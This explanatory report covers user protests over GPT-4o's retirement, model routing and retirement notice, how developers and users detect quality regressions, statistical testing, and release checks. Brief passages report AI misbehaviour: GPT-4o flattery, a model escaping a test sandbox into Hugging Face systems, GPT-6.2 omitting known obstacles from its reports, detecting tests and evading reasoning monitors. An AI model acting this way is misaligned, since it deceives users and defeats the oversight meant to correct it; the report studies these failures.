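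Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Words of grief and betrayal were not reliably more common in the posts about losing a choice. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", 51.6% appealed to rights, though that is a very small group. The pattern suggests that the way OpenAI made the change angered people separately from what they lost, but a comparison of posts can't prove it.

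Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. It found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 of them, and could assign each post up to two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
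| Style and quality of the answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social and ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history in work, study or daily life | 11.4% |

Wu's last category is the closest to dependence for work in Lai's study, and it overlapped with attachment even more, since users also gave trust or a relationship as a reason in 63% of its posts. In both studies, attachment was the more common theme, and practical use often appeared alongside it.

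Neither study can show how ChatGPT's users as a whole felt, because people who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care had little reason to post under a protest hashtag. The percentages also count posts, not people. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's 6,270 accounts posted about ten times each on average. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons by having five AI models and one person sort a sample of 200 posts again. For the six reasons in the table, their agreement was between 0.61 and 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to trust the rough order of the reasons but not small differences between them.

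### The second retirement

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. The company said it had restored the model the previous August because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and because they liked its warmth. It had since made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personable and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let OpenAI focus on the models most people used.

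The 0.1% usage figure may understate demand for GPT-4o. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could choose a model. If OpenAI counted everyone, and if one user in 20 paid, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. For every 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people a day. OpenAI had also helped keep the number low by no longer making GPT-4o the default and by routing some of its conversations to other models. Even so, a share of 2% would be small, and keeping an old model running takes computing power and staff.

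Protesters also disputed the claim that the replacements were good enough, as the fourth row of Wu's table shows. Others complained about the notice. Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of "plenty" of notice, especially as OpenAI had announced in November that the original GPT-5 models, which left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, would go in three months. Wu found a specific demand in 27,560 posts. Users asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46% of these posts, and asked for access to GPT-4o in 42%, a fairer transition in about 12%, and compensation or similar redress in only 1%.

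OpenAI's announcement did not give safety as a reason, though the company had earlier listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Some critics suspected hostility toward the model and its users. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and written, "I hope it dies soon." The post, since deleted, was one employee's view and doesn't show why the company acted. But there is a serious argument behind it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On that view, the strength of the protest is partly a symptom of the problem. But the argument isn't enough to judge whether a particular user's complaint is justified, and it doesn't apply to someone whose work got worse.

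GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days by Wu's count, which includes its brief absence in August, and had been the default for 451 of them. Business and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers had separate arrangements through the API.

### Routing, choice and notice since then

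*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) suggested in August 2025 that routers might still be the future of AI. Four months later, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan to the reasoning model. From December 11, they got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, was to "maximise choice".

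Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, gives a different reason, saving money. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and that it had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because people disliked waiting. The two explanations are compatible because the fast model was both cheaper and quicker. In the invented example, if free users remember to select Thinking for a tenth of their hard tasks, they solve 54% of those tasks, fewer than when the malfunctioning router sent a quarter of them to Thinking. The real loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI had also improved the fast model.

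Manual controls can fail too. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because people preferred faster answers. It accidentally shortened the Extended setting as well, which users select when they want the model to think longer. OpenAI restored that setting on February 4, after 25 days, far longer than the launch-day outage.

By October 2026, a customer's plan largely determined which model they used in ordinary chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list GPT-6 Sol for most paid plans and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go, with reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High. Free and Go users had gained a "Think" option on the website in August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Large organizations have more protection because they can turn on some older models for a limited time while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access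 for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

OpenAI now usually announces retirements in advance, but the length of the notice varies.

| Model | Announced | Left ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | November 2025 | February 13, 2026 | About 3 months |
| GPT-4o, second removal | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
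| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5 | September 16, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | 4 weeks |

The GPT-5.5 dates come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026), a Chinese news report that says the model launched on April 24 and was to go offline on October 14. That is less than six months, under a third of GPT-4o's time in ChatGPT. When models are retired sooner, people have less time to become attached to them, but those who rely on a model for work have to adapt more often.

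The complaints have continued. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, which it had introduced in July. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans considered the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior, and included the reaction "this is painful" in its headline.

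## Why do users often notice these failures before developers do?

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that it could hardly tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it started investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

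Users notice failures first less often than the public record suggests, because outsiders seldom hear about faults that developers find before release or quietly fix when nobody has reported them. But in several of the best-documented cases, developers received complaints before their own tests had shown anything wrong.

### When developers recognized and repaired each fault

This table lists the dates of recognition and repair separately. A blank means the date is unknown. "By" marks the latest possible date, usually because the company had already started a repair by then.

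| Fault | Start | First known complaint | Recognized by developer | Mitigation | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT nonsense | Feb. 20, 2024 | | By Feb. 20, 2024 | | Feb. 21, 2024 |
| Grok, ignored sources | | Feb. 22–23, 2025 | By Feb. 23, 2025 | | Feb. 23, 2025 |
| GPT-4o flattery | Apr. 24, 2025 | Apr. 26–27, 2025 | By Apr. 27, 2025 | Apr. 27, 2025 | Apr. 29, 2025 |
| Grok, "white genocide" | May 14, 2025 | May 14, 2025 | | May 14, 2025 | |
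| Grok, old instructions | July 7, 2025 | | July 8, 2025 | July 8, 2025 | |
| GPT-5 router outage | Aug. 7, 2025 | | By Aug. 8, 2025 | | Aug. 8, 2025 |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Aug. 5, 2025 | Early Aug. 2025 | By Sept. 4, 2025 | Sept. 4, 2025 | Sept. 18, 2025 |
| Claude, corrupted output | Aug. 25, 2025 | | By Aug. 28, 2025 | Aug. 28, 2025 | Sept. 2, 2025 |
| Claude, missing best token | Aug. 25 or 26, 2025 | | By Sept. 4, 2025 | Sept. 4, 2025 | Sept. 12, 2025 |
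| ChatGPT goblins | Nov. 2025 or earlier | Nov. 2025 | Nov. 2025 | Mar. 2026 | |
| GPT-5.2, shortened Extended thinking | Jan. 10, 2026 | | | | Feb. 4, 2026 |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Mar. 4, 2026 | Mar. 2026 | By Apr. 7, 2026 | | Apr. 7, 2026 |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Mar. 26, 2026 | | By Apr. 10, 2026 | | Apr. 10, 2026 |
| Claude Code, length limit | Apr. 16, 2026 | | By Apr. 20, 2026 | | Apr. 20, 2026 |

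The early August complaints were about Claude in general, so nobody knows whether misrouting caused the first of them. The last known repair of the missing-token fault was on September 12, on Opus 3.

Few of these detection lags are known exactly. For Anthropic's faults, we know only upper limits, such as 30 days for the misrouting and 15 days for the lost reasoning. Repairs could also be slow. According to FAUN.dev's dates, Anthropic took two weeks to finish fixing the misrouting.

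Developers can also recognize a failure in stages. On September 9, Anthropic told customers that one of its bugs had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and three days later it added Opus 3 to the list. OpenAI noticed the goblins in November 2025 but didn't trace their cause until months later.

Anthropic's two investigations were slow for different reasons. In 2025, the company received complaints for about three weeks before it started looking. In 2026, it began investigating in early March, soon after the first of the three changes to Claude Code, but engineers released two more faults during the investigation. Anthropic also took time to tell customers. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted by LeadDev, pointed out that the postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first problem.

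### What delayed Anthropic's investigations

Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and engineers also try them out by hand. In 2025, its evaluations missed the decline that users reported. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, if a wrong token breaks a line of code, Claude might run the program, see the error message and repair the line. A benchmark that scores only the finished program counts this as a success, but the user has watched Claude break working code, and the repair has used up part of their usage limit.

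OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in GPT-4o. But a developer can test for the right behavior and still miss a change by using the wrong settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the copies reasoned before answering, their behavior looked normal even if three-quarters of the advice had been harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same copies behaved worse the larger their share of harmful advice. This shows why a test at one effort level may not apply to a product that uses another, but the experiment used deliberately bad training data, so it doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause this problem.

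Overlapping faults made both investigations harder. InfoQ quotes Anthropic as saying that each of the 2025 bugs "produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". The misrouting grew worse the day after the company repaired the corrupted output on Opus 4.1. An engineer who watched only the total number of complaints could easily have concluded that the repair had failed.

In 2026, Anthropic employees often used a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning. One tested server-side message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. Anthropic has not explained how the queuing experiment hid the bug.

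The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, which made it slow to reproduce. If the display change hid it in 90% of sessions, an engineer who resumed ten idle sessions would still have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong, and might reasonably start looking elsewhere.

Privacy rules also slowed the 2025 investigation, because Anthropic restricts engineers' access to users' conversations. The restrictions protect people who paste medical details or confidential code into a chat, but they can leave an engineer with a report that Claude "got worse" without the prompt or the response. Anthropic said it was able to identify and fix the 2026 faults because people used Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

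### How many trials it takes to see a small decline

Even a good test needs a lot of data to detect a small decline. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 70% to 67%. Engineers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of catching a real decline, which statisticians call 80% power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of independent trials needed for each version is approximately

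n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Here n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2211) / 0.0009, or about 3,750. Because the difference is squared, detecting a decline half as large takes about four times as many trials.

This makes rare faults very hard to find in an average. The misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. Anthropic did not publish how much worse those answers were, but if their success rate fell from 70% to 50%, the overall rate would fall by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points, to 69.84%. Engineers would need about 1.3 million trials per version to detect that drop.

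They can reduce this number by running both versions on the same tasks, which statisticians call a paired test. It removes the differences between easy and hard tasks. If c is the share of tasks with different results on the two versions, and d is the overall decline, the number of tasks is roughly

n = 7.84 × (c − d²) / d²

Suppose 5% of tasks succeed only on the old version and 2% only on the new one. Then c is 0.07, d is 0.03, and about 600 tasks are enough. If the two versions' results on the same task were no more alike than their results on two random tasks, c would be about 0.43 and the formula would again give about 3,750.

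Pairing helps less with rare faults, since a task still has to reach a faulty server. Analyzing each kind of server separately helps more. To detect the difference between the 50% success rate on the faulty servers and the 70% elsewhere, engineers need about 90 trials from each group. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, they would find 90 affected ones in about 11,250 ordinary requests.

| Comparison | Decline | Trials needed |
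|---|---|---|
| Two versions, separate tasks | 3 points | 3,750 per version |
| Two versions, same tasks | 3 points | 600 tasks, each run twice |
| All requests, 0.8% of them misrouted | 0.16 points | 1.3 million per version |
| All requests, 16% misrouted, as in the worst hour | 3.2 points | 3,300 per version |
| Misrouted requests against the rest | 20 points | 90 per group |

Engineers don't know in advance which group to examine. If they divide the traffic in 50 ways and test each at the 5% level, they should expect two or three false alarms. They can compensate by lowering the level to 0.1%, but then they need about 200 trials per group, which is still far fewer than 1.3 million. OpenAI used this kind of division to trace the goblins to the Nerdy personality.

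Behavior can be divided in the same way. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behavior and found clear shifts in two of them, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, even though the overall score did not change.

These calculations assume independent trials, but test questions often resemble each other. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question but counted them as one unit, because a model that fails one will probably fail the others. Kaplan also cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them roughly 24% to 43% of the time. A simple safeguard is to first compare two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and if it often isn't, the test is unreliable.

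### The AMD analysis of Claude Code

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo of AMD published an analysis of her Claude Code logs on GitHub, which dated a decline in Claude Code's performance to February. Her data came from four software projects and covered late January to early April. *Claude Code's Performance Degrades Significantly* reports that her session files contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning, 234,760 tool calls and over 18,000 prompts. LeadDev reports that she concluded Claude had moved away from a "research-first" approach, in which it began by reading files.

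Her best-known result was that Claude's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. The logs did not always contain the full reasoning, so she estimated its length from the length of the signature, an encoded field attached to each reasoning block. In 7,146 blocks where she had both, signature length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.971.

Laurenzo suspected a change that hid the reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that this affected only the display and that Claude could still think as much as before. The dates support Cherny, since the hiding became widespread in March, after the estimated drop. The drop also came before Anthropic's three confirmed faults, so a more likely cause is adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced in February.

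The analysis is good evidence that Claude's behavior changed in Laurenzo's projects, because she counted recorded actions rather than relying on memory. It is weaker evidence about quality. Less reasoning does not always mean worse code, and her team may have been working on different tasks in March than in January. The thousands of files also came from only four projects, so they are not independent trials. A stronger test would have run the same saved tasks on the old and new versions of Claude Code, but an outside user can't always get the old model and settings back.

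### Studies of models that change over time

Academic researchers have been looking for such changes since at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would achieve if half the numbers were prime. Accuracy fell partly because the June version less often followed an instruction to reason step by step. The study does not show a general decline, since GPT-4 had improved on questions that required combining several facts and GPT-3.5 had become much better with primes.

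These were openly different versions, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a change in a model whose name stayed the same. The paper tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in early October 2025, using long conversations designed to reveal whether a chatbot encourages delusions. Compared with a test from mid-August, the balance of good and bad behavior had reversed. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so the testing method is less likely to explain the difference. Still, two tests can't show when the behavior changed or whether it also varied in between.

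More frequent tests can help. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of just over 100 everyday tasks that costs less than $50 to run on all the models it tracks. In a trial in late July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. But scores varied enough from day to day to change the models' ranking. With 105 independent tasks and a 70% success rate, comparing two days gives an 80% chance of detecting a decline only if it is about 18 points or larger. Repeating the same tasks every day improves the odds, as in any paired test.

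Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested the chatbots through their ordinary consumer interfaces. Twice a day for 30 days, five configurations of Claude, Gemini and Mistral rated 40 decisions by American presidents and 15 imaginary reforms. Vasilyev found three changes that were nearly invisible to users:

- On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data. On the same days, its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less beneficial.
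- Mistral's comments became three to four times longer on September 27, when its maker moved the account to a new interface. Its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale.
- On five days shortly before the release of Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 became more neutral. Scores of zero are normally at most 2.5% of its ratings, but they rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at another. The cause is unknown.

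To check whether these differences were due to chance, Vasilyev used permutation tests, which shuffle the dates many times and count how often a random grouping gives as large a difference. The Sonnet result is fairly convincing because the model's stated training date identified the days in question independently of its ratings. For Opus, Vasilyev chose the five days because their ratings looked odd, which makes a false alarm more likely. Vasilyev therefore also compared all the days before and after the release of Opus 5.5, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. That test may still overstate the significance if neighboring days resemble each other for other reasons. None of the three changes was necessarily a failure, since there is no known correct answer for the long-term effects of a presidential decision.

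### Tests of whether an API still serves the same model

Gao and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether a service's output still follows the same probabilities. They collect answers to the same prompts from two sources and compare them position by position. If answers differ more between sources than within the same source, the sources probably aren't running the same model in the same way. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, so it would miss a typical change about a quarter of the time. The researchers audited 31 commercial services with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. They found 11 deviations, far more than the roughly 0.3 false alarms expected on average.

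*You've Changed* (2025) proposes a similar comparison of text collected at different times. It suggests that developers share the work through community-run observatories.

Continuous monitoring increases the risk of false alarms because it involves so many tests. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored the probabilities of a single token, accumulated 42.8 years of hourly observations across all their endpoints. Testing each of these roughly 375,000 observations at the 5% significance level would have produced about 19,000 false alarms. They reported a change only if their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. This rule should prevent most false alarms, but they don't know how many of their 37 suspected changes were real, since no provider confirmed any of them.

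Some of the same researchers later developed a method that needs only the words a service returns. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* explains how to find prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely start of the answer. At a temperature of 0, even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so one of the tokens disappears from the answers. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using up to five such prompts for each, and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the hosting company Together AI had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

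The researchers requested only three answers per prompt each day, which makes chance results common. If both tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), and one token will seem to have disappeared. They reduced this risk by averaging over several prompts and counting only changes that lasted at least four days.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general trade-off. Monitoring software raises an alarm when a running measure passes a threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but later detection. The four-day rule, for example, would not have helped during the 16 hours when Grok was using its old instructions.

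*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* warns that a dishonest provider could also defeat some of these tests by recognizing unusual test prompts and sending only those to the advertised model. Ordinary rules can also block tests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests that Chauvin and colleagues relied on.

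API tests would have helped little in either of Anthropic's investigations. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and any odd result would have looked like noise. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, so an API monitor would have missed them. Tests like Vasilyev's, which use the product as customers do, are better suited to such faults.

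### What a complaint is worth

Together, users try the real product on a wider variety of tasks than any benchmark covers. But each user sees only a few results, so chance alone can make the model seem worse. If a model succeeds at 70% of tasks and someone gives it 20 tasks a week, at least half of the tasks will fail in about 5% of weeks. Among 100,000 such users, nearly 5,000 would have a week that bad even though nothing had changed, and some of them would probably post about it.

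People also tend to give a model harder work as they come to trust it. If it solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, a user whose share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 50% will see the success rate fall from 82% to 70%. A wave of complaints can make a model seem worse too, because users who expect problems find ordinary mistakes suspicious.

The most useful complaints describe something that these explanations can't easily account for. A Thai word in an English answer is strong evidence of a fault even if only one person reports it, and an engineer can search for similar cases. "Claude feels less intelligent" is much weaker evidence, though it was true for some users in both 2025 and 2026. A sudden rise in such complaints is a good reason to investigate, but their number is a poor measure of the damage because it also depends on publicity and on how many people use the product.

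Developers shouldn't dismiss complaints because the usual tests look normal. In both of Anthropic's investigations, the tests did not reproduce what users were experiencing. A better response is to ask users for the prompt, the answer, the time and the software version, then run the same task through the public product and an earlier version. If both do equally badly, the task may be hard.

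## What checks stand between an update and its users?

Before an update reaches all its users, it usually goes through code review, evaluation gates, use by the developer's own staff and a small release. If a fault gets through all of these, the developer depends on monitoring to notice it and on rollback to undo it.

Suppose a company retrains its assistant to be better at spreadsheets and changes the harness so that the assistant can open larger files. Each check could reveal different problems with this update.

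| Step | A fault it could catch | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code review and software tests | A file-size limit in the wrong unit | A bug that depends on code in another system |
| Evaluation gates | Worse results on a saved set of tasks | A new habit of praising users' budgets, if nobody tests for it |
| Staff use | Giving up halfway through a long task | Trouble with old office software that no employee uses |
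| Small release | Crashes on customers' real files | A fault in one file out of 100,000 |
| Wider rollout | Cut-off answers when many people open large files at once | Bad financial advice that takes months to do harm |
| Monitoring | A sudden rise in failed requests | Wrong totals that users don't notice |

Code review works best when the mistake is visible in the changed lines. The Claude Code bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning was harder to see because it involved the program's context handling, the API and the model's extended thinking. Anthropic learned that its AI reviewer could find the bug only if it had access to related code, so it began letting the reviewer read additional code repositories.

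Staff use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on one task for a long time. Employees ran into new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and built new tests based on those failures. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model also remembered its instructions less reliably during long tasks, which OpenAI addressed by changing the training. When the company replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved, its new controls caught far more of the bad actions. The replay covered only known failures, and the next model may fail in other ways.

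Releasing a model to a small group first limits how many people a fault can affect, but which faults are found depends on who is in the group. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model to customers in its Daybreak program before making it widely available. Daybreak serves vetted security specialists, who are a sensible first audience for a model that could help attackers but are unlikely to discover how it responds to someone asking for advice about a breakup.

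Staged rollout protects people only if each stage lasts long enough to reveal faults. Suppose a company gives an update to 1% of users on the first day, 10% on the second, 50% on the third and everyone on the fourth, and needs three days to recognize a fault. For every 100 users, the fault causes 1 + 10 + 50 = 61 days of bad service, compared with 300 if everyone had received the update at once. Staying at 1% for all three days would reduce the total to 3 days, although the company would probably take longer to recognize a fault that so few people could report. OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day and recognized the problem two days later.

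### When a better score hides new failures

Evaluation gates often compare total scores, which can rise even when many individual answers get worse. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse.

Suppose a company tests its assistant on 100 tasks. The old version solves 80 and the new one solves 83, so the update passes, even though the new version fails seven tasks that the old one solves.

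| | New version succeeds | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeded | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Old version failed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The change in the score is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, here 10 − 7 = 3. The same three-point gain could come with anywhere from 0 to 17 negative flips, since the new version could have fixed at most 20 old failures.

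Papers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all cases, which gives 7/100, or 7%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the old version's successes, which gives 7/80, or 8.75%. The second figure is closer to a user's experience, because people tend to build their work around what the model already does well. If someone relies on ten such tasks and each has an 8.75% chance of breaking, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will stop working, so they may well complain about an update that improved average performance.

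Some flips happen by chance. If a model solves 20 of the tasks about half the time, running the same test twice without any update would produce roughly five flips in each direction. The three-point gain could also be chance, since 17 tosses of a fair coin split 10 to 7 or more unevenly about 63% of the time.

Sheng and Lu removed this randomness by always taking the most probable token. They studied updates within four families of open-weight models, mostly with seven to nine billion weights. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each of the five main updates failed between 10 and 17 problems that the old version had solved. The old versions had solved at most 125 of the problems counted, so every update broke at least 8% of what had worked. One of these problems describes *n* cars driving in each direction along a road and asks for the number of collisions. The old version of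 the model Qwen correctly answered n × n. The new one answered n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs within a single group of cars, which gives 3 instead of 9 for three cars in each direction.

Sheng and Lu wanted to predict which answers would flip, so that software could send risky requests back to the old model. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler math. On harder math and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same text more often helped. No measure was best for every update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. Sending requests back to the old model worked as a demonstration, but the developer would have to keep both models running, and some of the comparisons require running both on the same request. The study also left out models that reason before answering, which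 many people now use.

Training can also reduce flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes the new version more compatible with the old one. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but about 10.3% of cases were negative flips, which the adapter cut to about 6.1%. In an update of Microsoft's small Phi model that improved accuracy by eight points, only about 3.1% of cases were negative flips, and the adapter slightly increased them. The paper generally found more flips where the overall gain was small. These models are old, but the pattern suggests that developers should check individual answers most closely when an update seems to have changed almost nothing.

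A gate that allowed no negative flips would have blocked all five of Sheng and Lu's main updates. Weighing flips by severity makes more sense. A new failure to format a table could count against an update without blocking it, while a newly dangerous answer about medication should block it whatever the total score.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, to let users opt in to an "alpha" phase in some cases, and to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

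OpenAI added sycophancy tests. Its GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, reported that the fast model scored about a third as high on sycophancy as the latest GPT-4o. The opt-in trials are harder to trace, since OpenAI promised them only for some launches. OpenAI suspended the long-running model in 2026, which shows that it will hold back a model because of its behavior, though in that case the users were OpenAI's own employees.

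OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes one review before staff can use a model in their ordinary work and another before public release. The company had tightened its rules after a July incident in which one of its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

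*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) is the fullest news account of OpenAI's checks on new models. OpenAI sees a major change in risk when staff start using a model, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Employees' everyday use was once mainly a way to check an update, but now the update has to pass other checks before they can use it. Some test for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of earlier work in Codex and measure how the new model behaves.

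Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes the results in a system card. Outside organizations also test the most capable models. Staff review the monitoring alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behavior has changed.

Most of these checks are for severe harms, such as cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. Replaying old Codex sessions could also expose a model that had become careless or forgetful, because the tasks are real. But 日本時事新聞 describes no check for flattery, and programming sessions would be a poor place to look for it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) also lists simulated deployment and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to expose bad behavior.

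### The regressions disclosed with GPT-6.2

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, 2026, the day before it published its account of the reviews. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) goes through the problems the company disclosed. Both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, a model might deliver a sales analysis without mentioning that one of the files was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this called "Blocker Deception".

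The models also became easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests they should refuse. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, and Mowshowitz considers the problem partly mitigated. Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading software that monitors its reasoning. Both changes make the checks less reliable. For example, a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a customer.

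OpenAI kept its promise to explain known limitations, but whether it kept its promise about blocking launches is harder to judge. Reliability and deception were among the problems it had said could block a launch. Failing to mention an obstacle is a reliability problem, and perhaps a form of deception, yet OpenAI released both models. It had promised to consider such problems, not to block every launch that had one, and it may have decided that the increase in omissions was tolerable. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. As with the goblins, a prompt compensates for a tendency in the weights. Customers who write their own instructions through the API don't automatically get this protection.

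*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned tasks too soon and wrote confusing summaries. One tester's project reportedly performed worse after days of attempted improvements. But testers praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed.

OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch and that some reviewers had missed them. If so, some of the criticism may have been out of date, but parts of the final version also had at most four days of testing. A late change can fix the problems testers found and still introduce new ones they have no time to find, so a developer should repeat the most important tests on the exact version it releases.

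### What Anthropic promised

After the three bugs of 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers. This may have helped when people complained about Claude Code in 2026. Anthropic says it could "immediately confirm" that its API and inference software were unaffected, but does not explain how. Monitoring the servers could not have prevented the 2026 faults, because those were in the harness.

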